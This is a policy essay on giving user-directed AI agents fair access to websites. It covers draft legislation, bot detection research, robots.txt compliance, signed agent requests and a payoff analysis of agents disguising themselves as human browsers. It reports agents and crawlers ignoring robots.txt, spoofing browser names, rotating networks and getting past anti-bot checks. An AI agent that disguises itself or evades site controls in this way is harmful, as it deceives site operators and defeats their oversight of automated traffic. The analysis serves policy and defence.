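A court can rule that an agent's maker isn't a hacker, but it would take a statute to make large sites admit agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed one. His office's June 2026 draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would give users the right to have an agent manage their purchases, posts and account settings on a large platform "on the same terms as a user".

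The draft sets many conditions. The user must expressly authorize the agent, the authorization must be limited in scope, and the user must be able to revoke it. The agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), even if the provider is someone who wrote the agent for her own use. Agents may not use their users' data for advertising or profiling, which partly meets the data rule that Fradkin and Imas wanted.

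Platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and offer outside agents an interface equivalent to any their own agents use. They could refuse an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent, but lost advertising isn't a listed ground for refusal. They could also refuse an agent that failed their security standards, but they would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication, report each refusal and give the provider time to fix the problem.

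For the rule this debate is about, three clauses matter most:

- A platform may set "reasonable thresholds" for the frequency, nature and volume of an agent's requests, and charge a reasonable fee beyond them. It may also limit usage. Any limit or fee must be roughly proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of serving the agent, and a provider can ask the FTC to review it.
- Nothing in the bill gives an agent greater rights of access than its user has.
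- The duties fall only on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in some month of the past year.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the introduced version as having the same main parts as the June draft: delegation on the user's terms, open interfaces, duties of loyalty and care, and registration with the FTC. The firm doesn't mention the thresholds, the fees or the 50-million floor, so it is safest to attribute those only to the draft, though they may well have survived. The introduced bill is 25 pages long, the same as the draft, according to its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

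The draft comes close to equal access with limits, but it contains no duty to yield. An agent that stays below the usage threshold never has to wait, even when the site is struggling and people can't load a page, while an agent that exceeds it may have to pay even at three in the morning, when it is delaying nobody. A platform could probably set a limit that applied only at busy times, since extra requests cost more to serve then, but that would be the platform's choice, and the agent would still have no duty to the other people using the site.

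Under the draft, an agent has duties only to its own user, which creates a conflict when goods are scarce. An agent may not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, and the user can't waive that protection. If a user tells her agent to get the last table and it yields to a stranger, it has arguably broken the law. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence saying that a user's reasonable expectations include any duty to yield.

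The Act wouldn't cover the restaurant anyway, or most of the small sites that struggle with automated traffic. It might not cover some large sites either, because the draft doesn't define "customers", and people who read Yelp without an account may not be Yelp's customers.

The bill is also written for a different kind of agent from Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that agents would enter by a separate "door", where the platform can check them, and that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's own browser. After the August ruling, a provider could register, accept the duties and pay the tolls, or it could put its agent in the user's browser and avoid all three. Unless the bill closes that gap, the more scrupulous providers will bear the duties and tolls. Platforms will have complaints too. The firm asks how far mandated access would give attackers more ways in, and notes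 that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands "book a good hotel in New York".

### Europe, Britain and China

Europe already applies this idea to bank accounts. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, a customer can authorize a licensed company to read her account or start a payment, and the bank must cooperate. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. The bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. An unlicensed agent that logs in with the customer's password has none of these rights.

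The technical standards under the directive also let a company fetch a customer's balance as often as she actively asks for it, but only four times in 24 hours when she isn't asking, unless the bank agrees to more. This is a cap rather than a duty to yield, because it applies even when the bank's computers are idle. But it shows that a regulator can grant a right to delegated access and still allow more frequent access when the customer is present.

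The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. It requires them to give a user, or a third party she authorizes, continuous access to the data she has provided or generated there. It therefore helps an agent read her order history but not place an order.

British hacking law might be stricter on agents than the CFAA. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to data on any computer and knowing that the access is unauthorized. Consent must come from someone entitled to control access. Perplexity's servers cause the user's computer to perform functions, so a British court could find it easier than the Ninth Circuit did to treat the company as the one seeking access. The company's best defence would be that Amazon's customer is entitled to control access to her own account.

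In China the leading dispute is about phones. In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a test version of an assistant built on its Doubao model, on a Nubia phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps, to compare prices across shops, for example. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, soon logged some users out, and shopping and payment apps also obstructed the assistant. Within days ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and restricted it in financial apps and some games.

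ByteDance stressed that the assistant worked only with the user's permission. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that permission and the assistant's place on the user's own phone might have been enough. Chinese law gives the platform more say. In a 2016 case between the social network Weibo and Maimai, a career-networking app, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that an app collecting user data through Weibo's developer interface needed Weibo's consent as well as the users'. Since October 2025, China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has also barred businesses from bypassing technical protections to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds, where this harms the competitor and disrupts the market. An assistant that only taps buttons may not be obtaining data in this sense, but one that reads prices off the screen to compare them comes closer to doing so.

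## Can a site tell an agent from a person?

Warner's draft bill would require agent providers to register with a regulator, and in Europe a licensed payment company must identify itself to the bank each time it connects. A duty to yield needs a similar way to identify agents on ordinary websites, because a booking site can't put people ahead of agents unless it knows which visitors are agents. Otherwise the duty would work only for agents the site recognises and those whose makers choose to comply.

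### What bot detection looks at

The name in the user-agent string is the easiest evidence to use. A site can act on it with a line of configuration, but any program can send any name, so this works only for agents that identify themselves.

The network address adds a little evidence. A request from a data centre probably didn't come from a person browsing at home, and security companies keep lists of addresses linked to past trouble.

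A site can also examine the browser. As a browser connects and loads a page, it reveals its version, the screen size, the installed fonts and the way it sets up encryption. These details form a *fingerprint*, which often shows that a program identified as Chrome is actually a simpler program. Finally, a site can watch behaviour, such as how fast a visitor requests pages and how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

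An agent working in its user's own browser spoils most of this evidence, because little except the behaviour differs from her own visits.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured how much a site can learn from what remains. They built a test website where seven agents, including Comet, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 attempts, and 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the agents from the students and from one another, and scored it with F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms and reaches 1 when there are neither. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser traits alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. People type unevenly and move the mouse along a path, and the agents mostly did neither.

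The 0.999 score depends heavily on the conditions. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task missing from its training, the behaviour score fell as low as 0.63, although adding browser traits brought it back above 0.93. The classifier also needed about a minute of activity to perform best. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separated six agents, people and older crawlers without a mistake in their lab, but the score was just above 0.6 after only three requests. A site must decide whether to serve a page when a visitor has just arrived and it has the least evidence, so an agent may have booked a restaurant table before the site is sure that it's an agent.

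Sites also miss agents that they could detect in principle. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test sites with different defences, including robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. Some of the agents got through every defence, but the researchers could tell all six from people by combining signals from the network, the requests and the browser.

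Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and repeated their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is on Cloudflare's own list of verified bots. It probably caught Manus because Manus identifies itself. The other six finished the tasks.

These measurements date from the first half of 2026, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. The next version of an agent may well type and scroll more like a person.

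### Wrong guesses

When most visitors are people, even a very good detector mislabels many of them. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them by agents, and its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It will flag 198 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it flags are people.

Those customers may not be a random sample. Someone who navigates by keyboard, dictates her text or lets a password manager fill in the form could look somewhat like an agent, since the mouse never moves and the text appears all at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their students don't represent all web users, and a test on students would probably miss most of the false alarms among disabled users.

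Wrong guesses usually matter less under a duty to yield than under a ban. If a site mistakes a person for an agent, that person waits a few seconds for a page instead of being blocked from it. But if the person is trying to book the last table at a restaurant, the mistake does just as much harm under either rule.

Many sites settle doubtful cases with a CAPTCHA. If each of the shop's 9,800 human visitors spent ten seconds on a puzzle, they would spend a total of about 27 hours a day. That might be tolerable if the puzzles kept programs out, but Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that advances in AI have made them easy to solve. Some newer versions instead study the visitor's cursor movements, cookies and browsing history, which saves people time but reduces their privacy.

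Another option is *proof of work*, in which the visitor's computer must finish a calculation before the page loads. The computation is small for one page but adds up over a million, so this method is suited to deterring crawlers. It does little to distinguish an agent from its user, because an agent that opens one booking page does about as much computation as the user's own browser would.

Agents suffer from wrong guesses too, as Muse did at Walmart, and this may be fairly common. On 30 September, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, checked the websites of 555 merchants that two payment processors name as clients. They used two test programs, a simple one and a full browser. Both identified themselves as automated and named their operator. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither program could read even the home page. The share was 29% among retailers and 43%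 among the 35 travel sites.

Some of those failures were timeouts or connection errors, and a shop might treat a famous agent better than a research probe it has never heard of. But several of the results are hard to explain as policy:

- Twelve of the 105 sites had published llms.txt, a file meant to help language models find their way around a site.
- Another 25 sites served the simple program and stopped the full browser, while 10 did the reverse.
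- At 63 sites, the server refused or throttled the request for robots.txt itself, so a program that wanted to follow the rules couldn't read them.

### How often bots follow robots.txt

If sites can't reliably detect agents, much depends on how many operators voluntarily respect site owners' wishes. Most studies of this measure compliance with robots.txt, which is only a request.

Enze Liu and colleagues ran two test websites for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt barred all bots, and the other's barred AI bots by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven of them obeyed the file. ByteDance's Bytespider read it but kept crawling. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, and the team could not establish why.

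Liu's team also asked AI assistants to visit. The ones built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed the file. But thousands of outside developers had made apps for ChatGPT, and the team found 23 separate crawlers that fetched pages for users of the most popular apps. One of the 23 read the file and followed it, and 20 never requested it.

Kim and colleagues at Duke University studied far more visits. On one busy university site, they made robots.txt stricter every two weeks and measured what share of each bot's requests followed the rule in force at the time.

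| Type of visitor | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Keep to one section | Stay out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Crawlers for AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Crawlers for AI training | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Bots complied least with the strictest rules. The 62% compliance figure for waiting overstates the effect of asking bots to wait, because a bot that visited only once was counted as having waited, and many bots were already that slow before they were asked. The figures in the assistants' row are the same as those for ChatGPT-User alone, so they describe that program, not assistants in general. Impostors using a well-known bot's name were probably responsible for some of the misconduct.

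The row for headless browsers, which run without a visible window, is the most relevant to agents and also the worst. Kim and colleagues think most of these visitors were scrapers that hadn't identified themselves, so the row isn't a fair measure of user-directed agents. It does suggest that polite requests achieve little with visitors nobody can identify.

They also found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt within a week. If a restaurant edited the file at six on a Friday to ask agents to yield, most of them would not read the request until long after the rush.

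The evidence from 2026 is more about what companies promise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. The makers of 16 give no clear account of how they treat robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or web access generally, and the makers of 21 document no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. Six agents explicitly use browser names like Chrome's and connect from home or local networks. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt in Liu's test, but OpenAI now warns site owners that it may not.

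### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, about a month after announcing that it would block AI crawlers by default, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *terms.txt* that, by Cloudflare's account, Perplexity still collected pages from sites that had barred the crawler it openly names. It did so under user-agent strings it had not declared and from networks that kept changing. Fast Company Middle East reports that Cloudflare also said Perplexity used other companies' crawlers to reach sites that had blocked its own.

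Perplexity replied mainly that Cloudflare had mistaken visits made on behalf of particular users for crawling. It also said it used outside crawlers much less than Cloudflare claimed. It didn't deny ignoring robots.txt on visits made for users. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, then seemed to suggest that blocking AI browsers such as Comet was a possibility.

Even if those visits deserved access, that doesn't explain why the requests needed to look like somebody else's, if they did.

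Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether Perplexity did what Cloudflare described, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity's product depends on reaching pages. A few months earlier, Kim and colleagues had observed Perplexity's declared crawler, PerplexityBot. About 90% of its requests complied when the site limited it to one section, but only 20% complied when the site barred it entirely. Those figures cover only requests made under PerplexityBot's name, so they can't show what arrived undeclared.

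### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth would let a site check the name an agent gives. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an agent from a company at agent.example opens the restaurant's booking page.

1. The company has already made a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
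2. The company's software uses the private key to sign the request. The signature covers at least the restaurant's web address and the address of the public key, together with the times at which the signature was made and runs out.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the place to find the public key.
4. The restaurant's server, or a service such as Cloudflare in front of it, fetches the public key and checks it against the signature. It can keep the key for later visits.
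5. If they match, the server knows that whoever controls agent.example signed the request, and it applies whatever policy the restaurant has for that company.

An impostor can copy the company's name but can't produce the signature without the private key. A signature made for the restaurant also won't work at the bank, because it covers the restaurant's address. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which limits how long a copied one would work. A site may also answer an unsigned request by asking for a signature.

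Web Bot Auth isn't yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The group planned to send the authentication rules to the IETF's leadership by the end of April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, but it didn't adopt its first official draft until 1 September 2026, according to the history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, expires in March 2027 unless someone revises it.

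Although the text isn't final, OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard were already signing agent traffic with the underlying method by January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. Cloudflare's Signed agents programme recognises such traffic, and other bot-detection companies have started to support it. But ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the *AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Wang and colleagues list Comet, Browser Use, Skyvern and OpenAI's own Atlas browser among those that don't take part.

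OpenAI therefore signed requests from the agent that runs on its own machines but not from the one on its users' computers. One practical reason may be that a private key shipped inside every copy of a browser would soon leak. To avoid that, the company would have to sign each request on its own servers, and would then learn which sites the agent visited. That would change little for Comet, which already sends screenshots to Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives makers another reason to put agents on users' computers, where signing is most awkward.

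### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature only ties a request to a web address. If the address belongs to OpenAI, the site effectively knows the operator. If it is a newly registered, unfamiliar domain, the site can only recognise the same party next time. Meunier and Major accept that an operator can also abandon one address and start again under another.

A signature also doesn't identify the user or show that there is one. It doesn't even show that a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes. An operator can add a signed statement of purpose, such as answering a question for a user. Chowdhury points out that the signature proves who made the statement and that nobody altered it, but the statement may still be false.

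A signature doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a company can sign 400 requests a minute as easily as one. For a duty to yield, the signature is useful mainly because the site can use it to identify whom to slow down and whom to hold responsible afterwards.

Signing requests wouldn't have settled the Cloudflare dispute, either. Perplexity could have used signatures to prove which requests were its own, but it couldn't have proved that an unsigned request came from someone else.

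### Showing that an agent acts for somebody

Meunier and Major deliberately leave users out of the protocol, so a site that wants to know whether an agent has a real person behind it needs something extra. One candidate is a *delegation token*, a short signed statement that a user has allowed a particular agent to do specific things until a set time.

In Chowdhury's design, the user's identity provider, such as a company she already signs in with, issues the token. It lists the agent's operator, the site, the permitted scope (such as reading subscribers' articles) and the expiry time. It replaces her name with a different pseudonym for each site, so the newspaper learns that a subscriber's agent has arrived without learning which subscriber, and two sites can't match their records of her. A thief who copied the token couldn't use it through another operator. Chowdhury's prototype, which also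 handles signatures and payments, added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request, so speed isn't much of an obstacle.

This could help with limits per person, which work poorly when one person runs 20 agents. If the identity provider gives all of a user's agents the same pseudonym at the restaurant, the restaurant can count them as one customer without knowing who she is. Someone with accounts at five providers would look like five people, which is still better than 20. Bandara and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which an agent would declare its identity, the person it represents and its intent with each request.

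The identity provider still knows who she is, and it may be able to tell where she sends her agents. *Anonymous credentials* are designed to hide that too. Cryptographers often explain them with an envelope lined with carbon paper. An office checks that you're a real person and stamps your sealed envelope, and the stamp goes through onto a slip inside. You take the slip out at home, and your agent later hands it to a site, which can see that the stamp is genuine. Neither the site nor the office can tell whose envelope the slip came from.

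If each slip works only once and the office gives everyone the same number, the slips also limit how much any one person can do. With five booking slips a day, a user who runs 20 agents still gets five attempts at a table. This is quite close to a fair limit per person, and it requires no names.

The slips show that a real person once collected them, but not that she knows about this errand or that she hasn't sold them. A ticket reseller could buy them from people who don't want to go to concerts. Whoever runs the office also decides who counts as a person, so someone without a passport or bank account may have trouble getting any. An agent that passes for its user doesn't need to show a slip.

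### Why a maker might disguise its agent

Suppose a finished errand is worth 10 points to an agent's user, and therefore to the maker that wants to keep her as a customer. If the site spots a disguised agent, it turns the agent away and the user gets no points. A short wait on a busy site lowers the errand's value by one point. A declared agent that must leave a scarce table to people still gets it one time in five, when no person wants it, so the errand is worth two points on average. The numbers are invented, but their ranking seems reasonable.

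| How the site treats declared agents | Agent declares itself | Disguised, site misses it | Disguised, site spots it | Disguise pays until the site spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks them | 0 | 10 | 0 | every disguised agent |
| Makes them wait when pages are slow | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Gives the last table to a person | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 in 10 |

If the site spots a disguised agent with probability *p*, disguise has an average payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*). The last column gives the value of *p* at which this equals the payoff for declaring.

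When a site blocks every declared agent, a maker can't lose by disguising its own. This happens in practice. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues studied an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service, and three of the four refused the declared test programs at the pages with the offers. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. The assistant hid nothing beyond what any browser does, but a maker comparing the results would conclude that an agent gets more access if it doesn't declare itself. Four merchants is a small sample, though, and in the larger census about three quarters of home pages admitted each declared program.

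Equal access alone solves most of this problem for ordinary visits. If declared agents are let in and only have to wait their turn, a site can remove the advantage of disguise by catching one disguised agent in ten. The problem is much harder when agents and people compete for a restaurant's last table. A site would then need to catch eight disguised agents in ten without annoying too many customers, and the laboratory results suggest it would have only a few seconds to do so.

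### Making it pay to declare

One remedy is to give declared agents benefits that disguised ones can't get. Under Chowdhury's scheme, only agents that sign their requests can use a subscriber's entitlements, buy paid content or get a signed receipt for what the site delivered. Receipts would matter to a shopper whose agent bought the wrong flight. The scheme offers less at a restaurant site that shows everyone the same page, though the restaurant could let signed agents hold a table for ten minutes while their users decide.

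A site can also deter disguise by penalizing the makers of agents it catches. Suppose a maker caught disguising its agents loses its good standing, and with it future errands worth 40 points. Disguise is then worth 10 − 50*p* points on average, where *p* is the share of disguised agents the site spots. For the last table, disguise stops being worthwhile once the site spots 16% of disguised agents, instead of 80%. Cloudflare already withdraws verified status from bots that abuse sites' stated preferences.

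But a penalty like this does nothing to an operator that can return under a new name and address the next day. It works only if newcomers get worse treatment than operators with a long clean record, which is hard on small developers who have done nothing wrong. Anita Srinivasan, a lawyer writing in Tech Policy Press, wants simple registration and exemptions for these developers, and wants competition authorities to watch how platforms use identity checks. She also argues that a cryptographic check would give computer-access law a real barrier to protect instead of just a request. Since the August ruling, that probably helps less against makers whose agents run in the user's own browser.

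Testing agents directly can catch companies that break the rules, without anyone having to guess who is behind each visit. Wang and colleagues gave each test visitor a web address that nobody else had, so they knew which agent had come. A regulator, or a company like Cloudflare, could do the same every week with the most popular agents and record whether they sign their requests and whether they slow down when a page asks them to. No customer would have to solve a puzzle, and nobody would mistake a person for a program. Companies with millions of users would have a good deal to lose from a bad result.

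Audits can't do much about agents that anyone may download and change, such as Browser Use and Skyvern, because no company is responsible for what each copy does. Browser Use's makers advertise that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". A site that wants those agents to yield has to go back to identifying them by how they move the mouse.

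## How much of the load comes from agents?

Programs now send more than half of the requests for web pages that reach Cloudflare's network. Most of those programs are crawlers, while the duty to yield is a rule for user-directed agents, so that figure alone doesn't justify the duty. The agents' share is hard to measure because any count of human visitors includes agents that pass for human.

### Crawlers and assistants on Cloudflare's network

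Chowdhury reports that bots made 57.5% of requests in June 2026, counting only requests for the page itself. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) counts every kind of request on the same network and puts bots at 35.5% for July to September. The figures probably differ because a person's browser fetches a page and then its images, fonts and scripts, while most crawlers fetch only the page.

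In the Cloudflare post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe bot traffic passing 50% as a milestone for "agent traffic". That is misleading, because the total includes search engines, security scanners and every other kind of bot. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) breaks down requests from verified bots, whose operators Cloudflare has confirmed. From July to September, AI crawlers sent 22.1% of these requests and AI assistants such as ChatGPT-User sent 3.4%. Even if every bot were verified, assistants would account for only about 1.2% of all requests.

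Cloudflare also sorts AI crawling by the purpose each operator declares. Training accounted for 47.6% of requests that quarter, crawlers with mixed purposes, such as Google's, for 38.9%, search indexing for 8.3%, and fetches for a particular user for 3.7%.

In 2025, Cloudflare found that training crawlers at their peak made 32 times as many requests as fetchers acting for users. Fetches for users grew more than fifteenfold that year. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was 13 to 1, down from 22 to 1 a year earlier under the same labels. The older figure of 32 isn't strictly comparable, because Cloudflare has relabelled the series twice since July. Fetches for users do seem to be catching up, though not steadily. Their share reached 4.8% in August and fell to 3.1% in September.

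### What other networks see

Akamai, which delivers web pages for large companies, also finds that training crawlers dominate. It counted more than 25 billion AI bot requests to commerce sites (Akamai, 2025) and says AI bot traffic on its network has risen by more than 300% since tracking began (Akamai, 2026). The security company HUMAN reports a similar pattern among its customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

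By contrast, TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that fetches for answers had already overtaken training crawls on its publishers' sites in the first quarter of 2025. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies. Digiday reports that from the second quarter to the fourth, training crawls fell by about 15% and fetches for answers rose by about 33%. Chatbots probably look things up on news sites more than on most others, because their training data doesn't cover recent events.

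| Measured by | Whose sites | Training crawlers | Fetches or agents acting for users | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | Its customers, over 20% of the web | 47.6% of AI crawler requests | 3.7% of AI crawler requests | Bot management |
| Akamai, 2025 | Its customers | Over 75% of AI bot activity | No figure | Bot management |
| HUMAN, 2025 | About 1,200 customers, mostly in retail, media and travel | 67.5% of AI-driven traffic | A tiny share of the total | Bot defence |
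| Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, August 2026 | Over 5,000 sites that use its analytics | 10.9% of all bot traffic | 3.8% of all bot traffic | Agent analytics |
| TollBit, 2025 | Publishers | Fewer than fetches for users | More than training crawls | Paywalls for bots |

Every company in the table sells something to site owners who worry about bots, and its customers probably have more bot trouble than the average site. The bot totals are therefore less trustworthy than the split between agents and crawlers, because a seller of bot controls has no obvious reason to understate the agents' share.

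TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that TollBit's publishers received one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits by the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) gives a higher share, based on another company's data. Neither figure separates crawlers from agents that somebody sent.

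### Agents that open a browser

Most of these counts also leave out the agents that click and buy, or mix them in with ordinary visitors. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports that agents such as Muse and Dots, which use a real browser for a person, made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November. Another 44% were bots. Without those, about one visitor in 300 was an agent.

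Packer's detection service is two months old, has a few dozen customers and will miss some agents that pass for people. But a figure this low doesn't help Packer sell agent detection.

Microsoft's analytics tool Clarity provides a rough check. It recorded 5.2 million sessions by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude agents across 230,511 sites, which Packer calculates is less than one per site per day. A quarter of the sessions reached a checkout and a fifth submitted a form, so these agents were carrying out tasks for users. Sessions rose by 88% in about three weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that HUMAN measured growth of 7,851% in a year, roughly an eightyfold rise from almost nothing.

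These shares make the earlier booking site example look rather extreme. On a Friday evening, 50 of the site's 650 users, or 7.7%, had sent agents. At Packer's share, there would be about two agents. Even if each agent opened 20 pages a minute, the site would serve 688 pages a minute, below its capacity of 1,000, and nobody would have to yield.

The site would run out of capacity at about 18 agents, or 2.8% of its users, which is eight times the share Packer found. If agents kept growing at the pace Clarity reported, they would reach that level in about ten weeks, though growth that fast rarely lasts.

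### How many requests an errand takes

The 20 pages a minute came from the platforms that spoke to Pattison and colleagues. Where researchers have counted requests, agents look much lighter.

In the *Proof-of-Agentness* experiment, 12 people and a set of agents did the same three tasks on a test site. The median human visit took 14 requests and the median agent visit took 10.5. The agents also waited longer between requests, about 3.2 seconds compared with 0.6 for people, probably because the model had to compute its next step.

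Fetching a page to answer a question usually takes even less. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services questions about pages on servers they controlled and logged the requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services sent a median of one request per question, while xAI's sent six in parallel.

The number of requests rose when the page failed to load. After a server error, OpenAI's service made three to eight requests in all and xAI's made five to seven, while Anthropic's stopped after one. When a page redirected in an endless loop, xAI's service followed up to 77 redirects. None of the services waited when the server's reply specified a delay. When an overloaded server returns errors, retries add to its load.

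But assistants can also spare a site some visits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch for anywhere from half an hour to more than a day, and reuse them to answer other people's questions. If 500 people ask about the same recipe in that time, the site may serve it only once. A stored copy doesn't help someone find a free table at a restaurant, though, because availability may have changed a minute ago.

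So one agent on one site seems to create no more load than its user would. The platforms' figure is more plausible if it describes how many pages an agent opens across the whole web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by 613 people. When a chatbot decided to search, the median prompt produced two searches with Claude and four with Grok, and some prompts produced many more than ten. Each search can lead to several sites.

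Suppose 1,000 people want a kettle and 40 shops sell them. If the people look for themselves, each might visit two shops and open five pages in each. If they send agents, each agent might check 20 shops and open three pages in each. The average shop would then serve 1,500 pages instead of 250.

| | People shop for themselves | Agents shop for them |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per shopper | 10 | 60 |
| Pages each shop serves | 250 | 1,500 |
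| Kettles each shop sells | 25 | 25 |
| Pages served per sale | 10 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that compares twenty shops differs from a person who visits two. Each shop serves six times as many pages for the same sales, because agents also visit on behalf of shoppers who would otherwise never have looked at that shop. An ordinary rate limit would never stop these agents, since each opens at most three pages per shop, fewer than a human customer does.

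A small shop that few people used to visit may welcome traffic from agents. An agent that finds the shop's kettle is the cheapest will buy it, while a person who looked at only two shops probably wouldn't have.

### Who slowed or crashed the sites

The best-documented strain is at the Wikimedia Foundation, where bots account for 65% of what it calls its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia explained in slides from 2025 that it keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres close to readers, and these handle most human requests. Crawlers also open obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

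This causes problems for people when something big happens. After the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, editors kept updating the article while large numbers of people were reading it, and each edit made the stored copies out of date. The main data centres then had to do more of the work, just when spare capacity mattered most.

Crawlers that collect pictures for AI models were largely responsible for the growth in image downloads that left Wikimedia less room for traffic surges like the one after Jimmy Carter's death, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's account in The Signpost (2025). The Foundation now has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to *Mining the commons*.

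Smaller organisations have had worse trouble:

- Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of people, found its shop offline in January 2025. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler had been trying to download the whole catalogue, using some 600 network addresses.
- Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, said in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth.
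- KDE, which makes a free desktop for Linux, had its developers locked out of their code-hosting server for a time in 2025 by a flood of requests from Alibaba's addresses. Reports blamed AI crawlers, though an address doesn't prove who was running the program.

Nobody seems to have documented an outage caused by user-directed agents. That is only limited evidence that they put little load on websites, because the documented outages date from 2024 and early 2025, when few people had an agent that could use a website.

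Newer data points the same way. Fayolle and colleagues left their test sites open from January to May 2026 and recorded the uninvited visitors. They saw crawlers and security scanners, but no clear match with the web agents they were studying. Few people would send an agent to an empty test site, though, so this is only weak evidence.

Site owners may also be blaming crawlers for some traffic that users trigger. xAI's service for answering users' questions gives browser names instead of its own. Its requests to Chen and colleagues' servers came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. In a small site's logs, this traffic would look much like a scraper hiding behind home internet connections.

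### Where limits would help now

A duty to yield that applied only to user-directed agents would not have kept Triplegangers online or cut Wikimedia's bills. Limits on crawlers might have done both, and they would be much less disruptive, because a training crawler can come back at 3 a.m. and its operator may not notice the delay.

Crawlers that build search indexes for AI are harder to classify. Their share of AI crawling rose from 1.3% to 8.3% in a year. They crawl partly so that chatbots can answer people's questions without fetching each page. A duty to yield that covered only fetches for a named user would not apply to them, though the same people benefit from the crawling.

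The evidence for putting the duty to yield on agents as well is mostly about timing. Cloudflare found in July 2025 that fetches for users rose and fell with the time of day, while training crawls followed no clear pattern. Agents therefore tend to arrive when people do. The 1.2% share is an average over three months and a fifth of the web, so the share could be much higher on a restaurant site at six on a Friday. No one has published figures for a site like that at its busiest hour.

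At today's traffic levels, agents would rarely have to yield server capacity, so the duty would make little difference to their users or to other visitors. It is best seen as a precaution in case agent traffic grows.

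## How an agent can give way on a busy site

Most of the parts needed to make agents yield already exist. Websites have long limited and queued requests, and some software updates download more slowly when somebody else is using the connection. Site owners mainly lack a standard way to ask agents to let people go first, and they can't count on agents to wait when asked.

### Rate limits that follow the load

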